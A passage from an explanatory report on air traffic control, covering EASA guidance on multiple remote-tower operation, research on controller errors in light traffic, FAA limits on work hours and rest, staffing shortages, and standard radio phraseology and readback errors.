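An aircraft with an engine on fire can take up all of a controller's attention, however quiet the other airport is. EASA says the controller can stop or delay traffic at the other airport, ask a colleague for help, or split the airports so that one workstation deals only with the emergency. Controllers in the German simulations thought splitting and merging airports showed great promise for coping with both too much work and too little.

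A split requires a free workstation and a colleague qualified for that particular airport, since European rules require a separate qualification for each one. EASA says experience so far shows that a controller can safely maintain three of these qualifications at once. In a centre with 14 airports, such a controller couldn't take over any of the other 11. The colleague must also be nearby, unlike the resting controller at Zurich. Stopping traffic at the second airport is quicker, but an aircraft already on its final approach there can't wait.

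### What EASA asks of providers

EASA's guidance is not binding, although the European regulations behind it are. Its main recommendation is to use multiple operation only "when certainty exists that workload and complexity can be managed". That is a demanding condition, but EASA gives no numerical limit comparable to the American MAP or the 70 per cent threshold in Eurocontrol's method. Each provider has to decide how many airports to combine, and which ones, through a local safety assessment, and the national authority must approve the result.

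The provider should write down how it will handle traffic peaks, including when to open another position and when to split the airports. Controllers need regular training for emergencies. They should have everything they need for all their airports at one workstation, and be able to see any part of any airport as quickly as they could from an ordinary tower. EASA explains that this means scanning often enough to stay aware of every aircraft and vehicle, not watching everything at once, which nobody can do from an ordinary tower either.

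EASA makes no recommendation on combining airports that have air traffic control with airports that have flight information service, because trials had covered only combinations of the same type. It advises providers to gain experience with one airport at a time first, unless their safety assessment supports a different order.

### Where is it in use?

When EASA published its guidance in March 2023, no provider was using multiple operation outside trials. Avinor, which had planned to start in 2024, began a live trial at its Bodø centre on 10 February 2026. The trial covered four pairs of airports: Rørvik and Namsos, Mehamn and Hasvik, Vardø and Berlevåg, and Røst and Svolvær. Avinor planned to run it until the end of September. It is unclear whether the service then became permanent.

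| Status in late 2026 | Place | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent daily service | None confirmed | |
| Live trial, planned for February to September 2026 | Bodø, four pairs of airports | One flight information officer for two airports |
| Plan | Bodø | One operator for up to three airports |
| Earlier live trials | Røst and Værøy; Cork and Shannon | One person for two airports |

According to CAPA's *Avinor launches trial of multiple operations at remote tower centre in Bodo* (2026), Avinor called itself the first in the world with multiple operation for digital towers. *Remote towers*, by the supplier Kongsberg, says that the company has delivered the first operational system with which one controller can manage up to three airports. This doesn't mean that anyone uses the system that way every day, and the 2026 trial used pairs of airports.

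The United States has started with a simpler arrangement. AVweb's *Digital Towers Operational at Two Airports* reports that the FAA has opened digital towers at Bartow in Florida and Kenai in Alaska, and plans five more. The article mentions no plan for one controller to serve several airports at once.

### Safety, savings and spare controllers

Controllers' associations have questioned the rules as well as the workload. IFATCA (2025) points out that ICAO's procedures refer to EASA's guidance only for single operation, so multiple operation lacks the same worldwide recognition. EGHD's position paper *Human dimension in remote tower operations* (2017) calls for clear agreements on who is responsible and who is liable when a controller in one country serves an airport in another.

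IFATCA (2024) cites European research which found that single operation has little financial appeal, although it brings staff together in one place. Savings therefore depend largely on giving each controller more than one airport. According to the eATM Portal, which sets out Europe's plans for modernising air traffic management, multiple operation is expected to need up to 25 per cent fewer controllers than single remote towers.

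Norway's expansion of its Bodø centre already requires each operator to be able to handle up to three airports, according to Inavate's *Air traffic at 23 Norwegian airports to be remotely operated*. The centre has 16 working positions, too few to keep all 23 airports open at once if each operator handles only one. Avinor may struggle to judge the trial's results impartially if its expansion depends on them.

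Providers reply that sharing a controller between airports makes better use of staff and gives them more flexibility when something goes wrong. An Avinor executive said it does so "without compromising safety" (British Aviation Group, 2026). The regional airline Widerøe and Norway's aviation authority are helping to evaluate the trial, so Avinor isn't the only judge. DLR's project coordinator adds that sharing a controller could help small airports survive, since their landing fees may not cover the cost of their own tower.

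A centre can provide that flexibility only if it keeps controllers in reserve. If one controller always handled two airports, a provider could halve the number of controllers on duty. The expected saving is only up to 25 per cent, probably because it allows for busy periods when each airport has its own controller. Cutting more staff would save more on an ordinary day but leave fewer people to take over the second airport in an emergency.

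## Why do controllers also make errors in light traffic?

The Zurich controller was responsible for only three aircraft when two of them collided near Überlingen. Such accidents are very rare, but a large share of operational errors, the losses of separation attributed to air traffic control, happen when traffic is light or moderate. Controllers may spend much of their time in light traffic, so some errors will occur then even if the risk at any moment is low.

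### Forty years of error records

FAA investigators have filled in a standard report on each error since 1965, and for years they rated the traffic at the time as light, moderate or heavy. In 1977 Kinney, Spahn and Amato found more errors in light and moderate traffic than in heavy traffic. Schroeder found that from 1965 to 1980 the share of errors in light traffic gradually grew while the share in heavy traffic shrank. In *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature*, Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues (2006) caution that the ratings were subjective and that investigators may not have applied the same criteria. The 1977 comparison also counts two traffic categories together against one.

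Canadian studies had similar results. Stager and colleagues found in 1989 that incidents were associated with low to moderate workload, and Stager and Hameluck reported the same pattern in 1990. That year the Canadian Aviation Safety Board examined 217 incidents chosen from 437 occurrences. According to the National Research Council, most of the errors happened in low-complexity traffic, and the board attributed 60 per cent to lapses in planning, judgement or attention.

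Schroeder and Nye provide the most detailed figures in their study of American en route centres, published in *An Examination of the Operational Error Database*, edited by Rodgers (1993). They analysed just over 2,000 reports from 1985 to 1988. Most concerned losses of separation, and the rest concerned aircraft that entered another controller's airspace without approval.

| Measure | Low | Middle | High |
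|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the traffic | Below average: 25% | Average: 39% | Above average: 36% |
| Aircraft the controller was handling | 1 to 6: 31% | 7 to 11: 45% | 12 or more: 24% |

The complexity ratings were still subjective. One investigator rated a situation with 3 aircraft as above average, and another rated a situation with 25 as average. The centres also differed widely. At Los Angeles, 53 per cent of the errors occurred with six aircraft or fewer, compared with 15 per cent at San Juan.

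### How risky is an hour of light traffic?

Suppose a controller works 1,000 hours, 70 per cent of them in light traffic, and makes 100 errors, half of them in light traffic. (Real errors are far rarer.) Suppose the sector handles 20 flights an hour in light traffic and 50 in heavy traffic.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 700 | 300 |
| Errors | 50 | 50 |
| Errors per 100 hours | 7.1 | 16.7 |
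| Flights handled | 14,000 | 15,000 |
| Errors per 1,000 flights | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Half of all errors occur in light traffic, but light traffic takes up 70 per cent of the time, so an hour of heavy traffic is more than twice as likely to contain an error. This is the base-rate problem, in which a share of errors indicates risk only when compared with the share of time. Light traffic would be riskier per hour only if it produced more than 70 per cent of the errors.

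Whether light traffic is safer also depends on whether errors are counted per hour, per flight or per conflict. In this example, the error rate per flight is slightly higher in light traffic. Conflicts increase roughly with the square of the traffic, so an hour with 2.5 times as many flights has about 6.25 times as many conflicts. A conflict in light traffic would then be about 2.7 times as likely to end in an error. A controller could therefore make fewer errors per hour in light traffic but handle each conflict less reliably.

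None of the early studies could make this calculation, because nobody had recorded how long controllers spent at each level of traffic. Schroeder and Nye acknowledged that their own data lacked this information.

*The Analysis of Occurrences Associated with Air Traffic Volume* (Li, Kearney and colleagues, 2021) compared 153 safety occurrences at a European provider in 2019 with the number of flights at each hour of the day. The 13 busiest hours had 17.2 occurrences per 100,000 flights, and the 11 quietest had 11.4. Per hour of operation, the busy period had more than four times as many occurrences. Quiet hours were safer by both measures, although the rate for them is based on only 25 occurrences.

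These figures cover the provider's total traffic, however, and the number of aircraft per controller probably varied less, because centres combine sectors at quiet times. The occurrences also include pilots deviating from clearances and aircraft straying into controlled airspace, which aren't necessarily controllers' mistakes.

### Different traffic, different errors

Schroeder and Nye also compared the number of aircraft in each error with the average for errors at the same centre. The mix of causes changed as this adjusted traffic level rose. This result is sometimes taken to mean that errors become more common, but it can't show that because every case in the data was an error or an airspace violation.

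| Contributing cause | Lowest traffic | Highest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in entering or processing flight data | 16% | 37% |
| Poor briefing when one controller relieved another | 2% | 10% |
| Coordination between controllers or facilities | 42% | 37% |

Coordination problems contributed to only 25 to 28 per cent of errors between these extremes. Their high share in light traffic suggests that controllers may be less careful to pass information to each other when little is happening, but the records don't establish this. Overall, traffic was only weakly related to the causes of errors.

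Errors in light traffic were also no milder than those in heavy traffic. In the same volume, Rodgers and Nye examined 1,053 errors from 1988 to 1991. Controllers were handling an average of 8.4 aircraft when they made minor errors and 8.5 when they made moderate ones, a difference too small to matter. Only 15 errors were classed as major, too few for a useful comparison.

Some of the traffic that counts as light may have been difficult, because even six aircraft can be hard work in a small sector. Lowry and colleagues found that the smaller half of American en route sectors handled 52 per cent of the traffic but had 64 per cent of the errors between 1999 and 2003. For a given amount of traffic, the error rate was therefore about 1.6 times as high in small sectors as in large ones.

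Other studies link errors to sector design. Rodgers, Mogford and Mogford found in 1998 that crowded radio frequencies and military or other restricted airspace predicted the number of errors at the Atlanta centre. Grossberg's earlier index of sector difficulty at Chicago may be less closely related to errors than it seemed. Mogford's review gave a correlation of 0.74, but Schroeder and colleagues give 0.44.

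### Twenty controllers watch fourteen errors

In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) studied what controllers notice in the minutes before an error. They used recorded radar and radio to recreate 14 errors from the Atlanta centre. Twenty working controllers each watched about three of the recreations, all from the area they were qualified in. The researchers blanked the screen two minutes before the loss of separation and again when it occurred. Each time, the controllers marked on a map the aircraft they remembered and answered questions about them.

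On average they marked 67 per cent of the aircraft. For those they marked, their answers were often wrong or missing:

| Item | Correct |
|---|---|
| Pairs that had lost separation or soon would | 86% |
| Altitude | 60% |
| Heading | 48% |
| Number in the call sign | 38% |
| Speed | 28% |
| Aircraft still carrying out a clearance | 23% |

Controllers' recall fell quickly once there were more than about eight to ten aircraft. Their accuracy about separation did not fall as the number of aircraft rose, which suggests that they gave up detail to keep track of what mattered most. Endsley and Rodgers think this way of dividing attention usually works but occasionally leads to an error. For example, a controller who has stopped following an aircraft after clearing it to descend may not notice that it is descending too slowly.

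Poor recall and errors also occurred in lighter traffic. Four of the 14 errors happened in traffic of below-average complexity, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 aircraft in the sector. In three of these, the original controller had misjudged how quickly aircraft would climb, descend or close on each other. In the fourth, the controller missed a mistake in a readback. All the controllers who watched these four errors marked both aircraft involved when separation was lost, so the aircraft were not hard to keep track of. Yet for two of the four errors, none of them had predicted the loss of separation two minutes earlier.

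In the error with only two aircraft, the original controller had seen the problem developing but couldn't prevent it. So in light traffic, controllers may have more trouble predicting what aircraft will do than remembering that they are there, though four cases are too few to establish this.

The Atlanta controllers were also only watching traffic, not controlling it. In a 1991 study that Endsley and Rodgers cite, trainees who were controlling simulated traffic reported altitude correctly 73 per cent of the time and speed 53 per cent. Experienced controllers should normally do better than trainees, so watching may have made the Atlanta controllers less aware. However, the two studies used different traffic, and a direct comparison would need the same controllers to both watch and control traffic.

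### Boredom, distraction or something else?

Boredom is the obvious explanation. In an experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, students watched 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. They missed about 4 per cent of pairs at the same altitude in the first hour and 13 per cent in the second, when they also took longer to notice the pairs they did detect. They noticed a more conspicuous signal, a row of Xs in place of the altitude, as quickly in the second hour as in the first.

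Studies of students who only watch are a poor guide to how controllers perform. Pigeau and colleagues tested 16 experienced air defence operators at their own consoles and found that performance declined only on the night shift, in one size of sector and for one type of target. The National Research Council also disputes that watching is easy. People rate it as demanding work, and in one simulated control task, warning them of conflicts in advance lowered their workload, although it left them with less to do. A controller with few aircraft may therefore be tired from watching for something that rarely happens.

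The evidence for distraction comes more directly from actual errors. Distraction contributed to 5 of the 14 errors at Atlanta, but to only one of the four that occurred in easy traffic. Endsley and Rodgers also cite an analysis of incidents that pilots and controllers reported voluntarily. When controllers had failed to look at available information, the reason was distraction in 53 per cent of cases, high workload in 18 per cent and poor vigilance in 12 per cent. Voluntary reports aren't a representative sample, and controllers may admit to distraction more readily than to boredom.

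Controllers might instead make errors because they relax after a busy spell. Lowry and colleagues examined traffic in the half hour before and after each of 52 errors and found that it had peaked before 61 per cent of them and peaked after 30 per cent. But a conflict that starts during the peak can become a loss of separation several minutes later, even if no one has relaxed. In the European data, traffic was heaviest at 11 am, and the rate of occurrences per flight was about twice as high from 2 to 5 pm as from 11 am to 1 pm. That fits the explanation, but the rate was higher still at 9 and 10 am, before the peak.

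Quiet shifts also have fewer people who could catch a mistake, as at Überlingen. The evidence that this contributes to ordinary errors is indirect. When the FAA cut the number of supervisors at its en route centres between 1992 and 1995, errors increased, and Kirk, Mayberry and Lesko found that the cuts accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in errors. They found no such relationship at towers or terminal facilities, and they did not separate quiet shifts from busy ones.

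Inexperience is also an incomplete explanation. Schroeder and Nye found that centres with a higher proportion of fully qualified controllers had fewer errors, after allowing for the amount of traffic. Several other studies found more errors among controllers who had been certified for five years or less. Inexperience would explain errors in light traffic in particular only if supervisors tended to give newer controllers the quieter work, which is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

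Low alertness could matter too. Stager and colleagues found many errors late at night and early in the morning, when traffic is light and controllers may be short of sleep. Li and colleagues asked 57 controllers to rate how alert they usually felt at each hour of the day. Occurrences were more common at the hours when controllers felt most alert, because those hours were also busy. Once the researchers allowed for traffic, the link between alertness and occurrences was too weak to distinguish from chance. Traffic was still linked to occurrences after they allowed for alertness.

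This is reasonable evidence that sleepiness was not the main cause of that provider's occurrences overall, but weak evidence about any single error at 3 am, because the ratings were averages from memory and did not come from the controllers involved at the time.

### Giving controllers enough to do

Facilities usually respond to light traffic by combining sectors, which gives the remaining controller more aircraft. But it can also leave that controller with a second frequency and more procedures to remember, as at Zurich and Washington. Combining sectors should help if errors in light traffic come from boredom, but it could make the problem worse if they come from distraction or from having no colleague to notice a mistake.

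Providers can also rotate people between positions and shifts. Controllers told Li and colleagues that anyone who worked only nights would be poorly prepared for heavy daytime traffic. Rotation keeps controllers in practice at handling heavy traffic and breaks up long periods of monitoring, but each change of controller requires another briefing.

A minimum level of activity is harder to define than a maximum. The American, European and Brazilian methods for setting sector capacity give only a maximum number of aircraft. Pointless tasks would be a poor substitute for traffic because they could distract the controller. It makes more sense to leave controllers some of the work that keeps them informed. For example, the National Research Council says that updating arrival times by hand takes effort but helps a controller remember the flights. Endsley and Rodgers similarly recommend automation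 that keeps the controller making decisions.

Training may improve monitoring. Practice can make people more willing to report a possible problem, which reduces, but does not eliminate, the decline in performance over a long watch. In a 1981 study by Bisseret, experienced controllers were more willing than trainees to call for a correction when they saw a possible conflict.

No one knows how much any of these measures reduces errors. Schroeder and colleagues counted 222 initiatives to prevent operational errors between 1986 and 2005, but the FAA had not followed them up systematically enough to learn which had worked. The researchers recommended collecting data on normal operations as well as on errors. If the FAA recorded how many hours controllers spend at each level of traffic, it could calculate whether an hour with three aircraft is riskier than an hour with eight, and whether combining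 sectors changes the result.

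## How long may a controller work, and what are the limits based on?

A sector's declared capacity does not depend on how long ago its controller took over or how much they slept. The United States addresses fatigue through separate limits on working hours. According to *FAA Air Traffic Controller Scheduling Practices* (2013), these limits come from the FAA's orders and its contract with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). Managers and union representatives at each facility negotiate a schedule every year. The FAA can amend an order by issuing a notice, so it can tighten or relax many of the limits without a new law.

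### The American limits in late 2026

Most of the figures are in the FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities*, part of its order on running air traffic facilities. One of them, a rest requirement, does not apply in 2026 because the FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) suspended it for the whole year. A midnight shift is one with most of its hours between 10:30 pm and 6:30 am.

| What the rule covers | Limit | Where it comes from |
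|---|---|---|
| Time on position before relief | 2 hours, as a goal | Union contract |
| Operational work in one shift | 10 hours | FAA order |
| Rest between shifts | At least 10 hours | FAA order |
| Rest before a midnight shift | At least 10 hours in 2026, normally 12 | FAA order and notice |
| Rest after a midnight shift | At least 12 hours | FAA order |
| Ten-hour midnight shifts | No more than 4 in any 6 days | FAA order |
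| Shifts without a regular day off | No more than 6 | FAA order |
| Continuous time off | At least 30 hours in every 7 days | FAA order |

The two-hour limit is the weakest of these. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (2009), who audited three Chicago facilities for signs of fatigue, called it a "mutual goal" of the FAA and the union. The FAA's order requires only that supervisors make sure breaks are "of a reasonable duration". The goal also does not apply to supervisors, such as the one on duty at Washington.

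The other limits allow a 60-hour week. A controller could work from 7 am to 5 pm every day from Monday to Saturday, and the schedule would comply with the order because it leaves 14 hours between shifts and 38 hours off at the weekend.

### Five shifts in 86 hours

Many American controllers work a compressed schedule called the 2-2-1, or the rattler, which consists of two evening shifts, two day shifts and a midnight shift. The inspector general gave the following example in 2009, when the minimum rest was 8 hours. The days of the week have been added.

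| Shift | Hours | Rest afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday evening | 4 pm to midnight | 14 hours |
| Tuesday evening | 2 pm to 10 pm | 9 hours |
| Wednesday day | 7 am to 3 pm | 15 hours |
| Thursday day | 6 am to 2 pm | 8 hours |
| Thursday night | 10 pm to 6 am on Friday | 82 hours, until Monday at 4 pm |

The controller works 40 hours in a span of 86. The schedule is also called counterclockwise, because the shifts move earlier in the day. The hardest change is on Thursday, when the controller finishes at 2 pm and must return at 10 pm for a night shift. With an hour's travel each way and an hour for meals, that leaves five hours for sleep, all in the afternoon and early evening, when many people find it hard to sleep.

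Controllers told the auditors that they generally liked the schedule, which has only one midnight shift a week and a three-day weekend of 82 hours. Someone who works from 8 am to 4 pm, Monday to Friday, gets 64 hours. At O'Hare airport's tower, 86 per cent of the controllers in the sample had at least one rest of less than 10 hours in their weekly schedule, and at the Chicago en route centre 66 per cent did. Some controllers had swapped shifts to get these short rests. Others avoided them by taking leave or swapping back, so controllers had short rests less often than the schedules show.

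### Why the 12-hour rest before midnight shifts didn't last

When the inspector general reported in 2009, the FAA was planning to raise the minimum rest from 8 hours to 10. In 2016, the minimum before a day shift was 9 hours. NATCA (2016) defended that rule with biomathematical modelling, which uses equations to predict people's alertness from their sleep and work times. The 10-hour minimum for all shifts took effect on 12 January 2025, under the FAA's *Basic Watch Schedule* (2025).

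A panel of independent experts prompted this change. In December 2023, the FAA's administrator asked them to compare controllers' schedules with the latest research on sleep. Their April 2024 report listed 58 opportunities to reduce fatigue risk, according to Robards, a writer for the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. The panel suggested 10 to 12 hours off before every shift, and said that controllers might need more before midnight shifts because of when they have to sleep. In a directive that month, the FAA (2024) ordered an immediate change, but then delayed it to negotiate with the union.

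The resulting *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which the FAA and NATCA signed in July, required 10 hours off between shifts and 12 hours off both before and after a midnight shift. It also called for a joint group to find alternatives to the 2-2-1 so that the FAA could eliminate it, starting with the 2026 schedules.

The 12 hours off before a midnight shift proved hard to staff, apparently because the preceding day shift ends too late. Under the FAA's order, an eight-hour day shift before an eight-hour midnight shift can't begin before 5:30 am, so it ends at 1:30 pm at the earliest. The controller then can't return until 1:30 am, and somebody else has to cover the first part of the night. For 2025 only, the agreement let some controllers work a shorter day shift before a midnight shift. Someone who worked from 5:30 to 11:30 am could return at 11:30 pm, but the facility then had fewer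 people in the early afternoon.

In July 2025 the two sides suspended the requirement for 2026. NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025) told members that the requirement was straining already understaffed facilities. The FAA added that a 10-hour rest "aligns with industry rest standards", according to FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*. But the panel had said that midnight shifts in particular might need more rest, and other industries' use of 10 hours doesn't show that a controller can get enough sleep between 2 pm and midnight.

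The 2-2-1 schedule continued with small changes. If the controller in the example starts an hour later on Wednesday and two hours later on the last shift, every rest period is at least 10 hours and the long weekend shrinks only from 82 hours to 80. A writer on PointSixtyFive, a controllers' forum, described the same pairing (a shift from 6 am to 2 pm followed by one from midnight to 8 am) as the return of the "Rattler".

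NATCA suggested that facilities consider a week of four ten-hour shifts instead. This would remove the hardest shift change in the 2-2-1, because the FAA doesn't allow a day shift immediately before a ten-hour midnight shift. The two sides postponed their review of the 2-2-1 until the 2027 schedules. The suspension expires on 31 December 2026, after which the 12-hour rule returns unless the FAA extends the exemption.

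### Who works while a colleague sleeps?

Until August 2026, the FAA's order barred supervisors from letting anyone sleep while they had duties assigned. The FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026) limited the ban to the rooms where controllers separate aircraft. Controllers may nap elsewhere during a break on a midnight shift, as the FAA and the union agreed in 2024. They also planned to set a minimum length for these breaks that would include enough time to wake up fully before returning to work, but the notice doesn't set one.

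A nap can make a controller more alert later in the night, but someone else has to handle the traffic in the meantime. At facilities that combine a tower with approach control, the FAA requires at least two fully certified controllers on a midnight shift, unless none are available. When traffic permits, one may take over all the work while the other has a meal or a break. The arrangement at Zurich on the night of the Überlingen collision was similar, but the resting controller was away for much longer than a meal break.

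When a controller is alone in an area between midnight and 5 am, the FAA requires the neighbouring facility to speak to them by phone or see them accept the handoff on the computer before sending them an aircraft. If the controller doesn't respond, the facility's staff must immediately find out what has happened. This check would reveal a controller who had fallen asleep, but only if an aircraft was on its way, and it wouldn't reveal one who was awake but too tired to notice a conflict.

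### Is two hours the right limit?

Laboratory studies suggest that people get worse at monitoring well within two hours. The simulator study that the NTSB cited and Thackray and Touchstone's experiment with students would support a limit nearer 90 minutes than 120 if their results applied directly to working controllers. But controllers also talk to pilots and make decisions, which may keep them more alert.

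*Four Degrees of Separation* (Darby, 2012) describes an FAA study in which Bailey compared 290 operational errors with about 1.4 million records of how long controllers had been on position. The errors occurred in 2006 at the six en route centres with the most errors. More of them happened in the first 30 minutes on position than later. Taken alone, this would suggest that controllers are safest once they have settled in.

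The count is misleading for the same reason as the share of errors in light traffic. Everyone who takes over a position works the first ten minutes, but many leave before the end of the second hour. So Bailey divided the errors in each ten-minute interval by the number of controllers still on position.

| Time since taking over | Errors per 100,000 controllers on position |
|---|---|
| 80 to 100 minutes | 2 in each ten-minute interval |
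| 110 to 120 minutes | 6 |
| Average of all ten-minute intervals | 4 |

The study describes its average of 4 errors per 100,000 as the risk each time a controller takes over a position, but that doesn't fit its totals. If each record covers one spell on position, 290 errors in 1,397,206 spells is about 21 per 100,000. The average of 4 is the risk in ten minutes. The risk per spell is about five times that, so an average spell probably lasted around 50 minutes, and relatively few controllers came close to two hours.

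The error rate was highest in the last ten minutes before the two-hour mark, which is some support for a limit there. But the rate was lowest only ten minutes earlier, and fatigue should build up gradually, so a threefold jump in so short a time may be partly chance. For instance, if 50,000 controllers were still on position in that last interval, a rate of 6 per 100,000 would mean three errors, and one fewer would bring the rate down to the average. The controllers who stayed longest may also have been working on short-staffed shifts or in unusual traffic, either of which could affect the error rate.

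A shorter limit also has a drawback, because it means more handovers. A controller who spends four hours of a shift on position takes over twice if each spell lasts two hours, and four times if each lasts one hour. Bailey assumed that errors soon after taking over were partly due to poor briefings from the previous controller. With more handovers, controllers would have more chances to leave something out of a briefing.

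A limit of around one and a half to two hours therefore seems sensible, but the evidence doesn't favour exactly 120 minutes. A limit in minutes also doesn't distinguish between easy and difficult work. The inspector general contrasted controllers in charge of O'Hare's runways, who instruct many aircraft and have to concentrate hard, with those who issue clearances to aircraft that haven't started moving. None of the three Chicago facilities had any written guidance on how often to rotate people through the harder positions.

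The FAA could have had better evidence if its investigators had recorded more about the controllers who made errors. The inspector general reviewed the reports on all 41 of the most serious errors at the three facilities in fiscal years 2007 and 2008. The forms required the controller's time on position but not their overtime. At the en route centre, final reports gave a controller's schedule only as a "rotation", without the days or shifts, so investigators couldn't tell whether an error had followed an 8-hour rest or a long weekend.

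### Short of staff, long on overtime

Controllers don't always get even the required rest. The 2024 panel found several violations of the existing limits, and in May of that year the FAA (2024) reminded staff what the limits were. Local managers still draw up schedules and record working time by hand, which makes violations harder to find.

Much of the strain, however, arises within the legal limits. According to The Public's Radio's *Air traffic controllers say a push to modernize equipment won't fix deeper problems*, the FAA has fewer than 11,000 certified controllers, more than 3,000 below its target. The National Academies found that over the past decade the agency hired only two-thirds of the controllers its own staffing models called for. NATCA says that more than 41 per cent of certified controllers work the 60-hour week that the order allows, in ten-hour days, six days a week.

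The union's figure may count scheduled shifts rather than shifts worked. In the 2009 audit, 18 of 66 controllers at O'Hare were scheduled for a six-day week, but only 8 worked all six days, because the others took leave on another day. At Chicago's terminal radar facility, 12 of 16 worked all six. The auditors judged the effect on fatigue negligible at the time. Both facilities then had more staff than the FAA's target range, though many were trainees, so the audit is weak evidence that fatigue is negligible in a workforce that is now thousands short.

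The FAA's workforce plan for 2026 to 2028 says that overtime levels from 2023 to 2025 "far exceed any reasonable use of mandatory overtime", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The plan says that chronic overtime causes fatigue and burnout, and eventually drives controllers to leave. Those who remain then have more shifts to cover. The 2024 agreement was meant to interrupt this cycle. In it, the FAA promised not to require overtime on more than two consecutive sets of days off, unless the controller volunteers for a third.

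Hiring will help only gradually. The FAA took on a record 2,235 trainees in the 2026 fiscal year, but in the last stage of training they handle real traffic while a certified controller watches, ready to correct mistakes. Officials at all three Chicago facilities told the auditors that supervising trainees can be tiring because the instructor remains responsible for separation. Certified controllers at a facility with many trainees may therefore have more work before they get any relief.

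The FAA also wants controllers to spend more of each shift on position. AVweb's *Senators Press FAA Over Controller Pay Raise* reports that controllers average about four hours on position in an eight-hour shift, and that the FAA thinks better scheduling could raise this above five. Five hours would add 25 per cent to time on position without extra staff. It would also comply with the two-hour goal, for example in spells of two, two and one hours. Controllers spend some of their present four hours off position on training, briefings and other duties, so the change could reduce paperwork or rest, depending on how managers made it. Two senators objected that it would undermine safety and drive out controllers who were already overworked.

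In October 2026 the FAA and NATCA agreed on a 2.8 per cent pay rise in return for new working practices, according to AVweb's *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase*. Facilities will introduce time tracking, and managers and union representatives will write scheduling guidelines based on expected traffic. If the new records include each period on position and each rest, the FAA could use them to repeat Bailey's study with a much larger sample of errors and check whether the error rate rises after a short rest or a sixth day of work.

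## How do standard phrases, procedures and text messages reduce the work per aircraft?

A controller can handle more traffic if each aircraft takes less attention, and much of that attention goes on talking. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues examined ten hours of radio recordings from the Kansas City en route centre in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (2017). Somebody was speaking 35 per cent of the time on average, and 64 per cent of the time in the busiest hour. The frequency was busiest during heavy traffic, storms and turbulence, when pilots also had the most reason to call.

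### A clearance and its readback

Suppose a controller wants an aircraft to climb to 12,000 feet. The table splits the clearance and the readback into their parts.

| Part | Controller's words | Pilot's words | What the controller can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call sign | "Aircraft 123" | "Aircraft 123", usually at the end | The right crew answered |
| Action | "climb and maintain" | "climb and maintain" | They will climb, then level off |
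| Value | "one two thousand" | "one two thousand" | They will level off at 12,000 feet |

A standard instruction starts with the call sign, so every other crew on the frequency knows at once that the rest is for someone else. "Climb and maintain" includes the instruction to level off. When the pilot reads the instruction back, the controller has three items to compare with what they said, which is much easier than interpreting an answer in the pilot's own words.

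Leaving out a standard word can make a number ambiguous. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) reports that pilots commonly answer "down to two five zero" both when told to slow to 250 knots and when told to descend to flight level 250, which is about 25,000 feet. A controller who has just given the crew both a speed and an altitude can't tell which one they heard.

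Moving an aircraft to the next sector's frequency also follows a fixed pattern:

1. The controller tells the crew which frequency to use.
2. The crew read it back.
3. They change frequency and give the next controller their call sign and altitude.
4. That controller acknowledges.

Frequency changes made up half of all clearances and instructions at Kansas City. Together with replies to crews checking in, they accounted for 61 per cent of the controllers' transmissions, so most transmissions were about moving aircraft between frequencies rather than keeping them apart. These exchanges, including the short waits for an answer, occupied the frequency for about two of the ten hours.

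Prinzo and colleagues found that an aircraft in an en route sector needed about ten messages, counting those from both controllers and pilots, and 28 seconds of airtime. In an earlier study of terminal facilities, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found about 13 messages and 76 seconds per aircraft.

### How often do readbacks go wrong?

The Kansas City recordings contained nine readback errors in 1,169 clearances and instructions, or 0.77 per cent. Eight were wrong frequencies and one was a wrong altitude. The controllers corrected seven of the errors and missed two, or 22 per cent. An earlier study by Cardosi, from 1993, found almost the same error rate (0.76 per cent), but controllers in that study missed only 11 per cent of the errors. Nine errors are too few to show whether controllers had become worse at catching them, because the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 60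 per cent.

At Kansas City's rate, an error would slip past the controller about once every five hours. Most would be wrong frequencies, which are less dangerous than wrong altitudes but not harmless. Lennertz and colleagues cite an analysis of incident reports in which commercial aircraft that lost contact with the controller did so for an average of 16 minutes.

Prinzo and colleagues analysed 51 hours of recordings from five centres and found a much higher rate, with about 4 per cent of readbacks containing a wrong or transposed item. They had asked for recordings with heavy international traffic and used a very detailed coding scheme, so the Kansas City pilots weren't necessarily more careful. They classed 71 per cent of readbacks as faulty, but nearly all of those without a wrong or transposed item had only left something out, usually a word such as "point" or "thousand".

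Each message's complexity score was the number of digits and key words it contained. For example, "Contact Minneapolis Center 118.8" scores 6. Pilots repeated 72 per cent of messages perfectly when the score was 3 or less, but under 15 per cent when it was 7 or more, mostly because they left words out. Complexity had no statistically significant effect on how often they got items wrong or transposed them, but the number of topics in a message did have one. Pilots were more likely to make these errors when a message combined an altitude, a speed and a heading than when it gave only an altitude.

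The researchers recommended no more than three topics per transmission, with route clearances sent separately. According to their summary, errors increased once a message had two topics, so a limit of two would fit the evidence better. But splitting a message means repeating the call sign and waiting for another readback, which takes time on a busy frequency. Controllers tend to speak faster when the frequency is nearly full, and Lennertz and colleagues warn that this makes misunderstandings more likely and leaves less time for readbacks.

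Schroeder and colleagues found that few readback errors lead to an operational error, yet a sizeable share of operational errors involve a readback error. Both can be true because controllers issue so many clearances. Suppose a million clearances produce 8,000 readback errors, and 20 of those lead to an operational error. That is one readback error in 400. If there were 100 operational errors altogether, readback errors contributed to a fifth of them.

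### Settling most cases in advance

A controller doesn't have to describe anything the crew can find on a chart. The *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026), from L3Harris, the FAA's contractor for text messaging, shows how this shortens the instructions for an aircraft that has to wait in a holding pattern. If the pattern is on the chart, the controller gives the place, the words "as published", an altitude and a time to expect further clearance. Otherwise, the controller must also specify the inbound track and the direction and details of the turns and legs.

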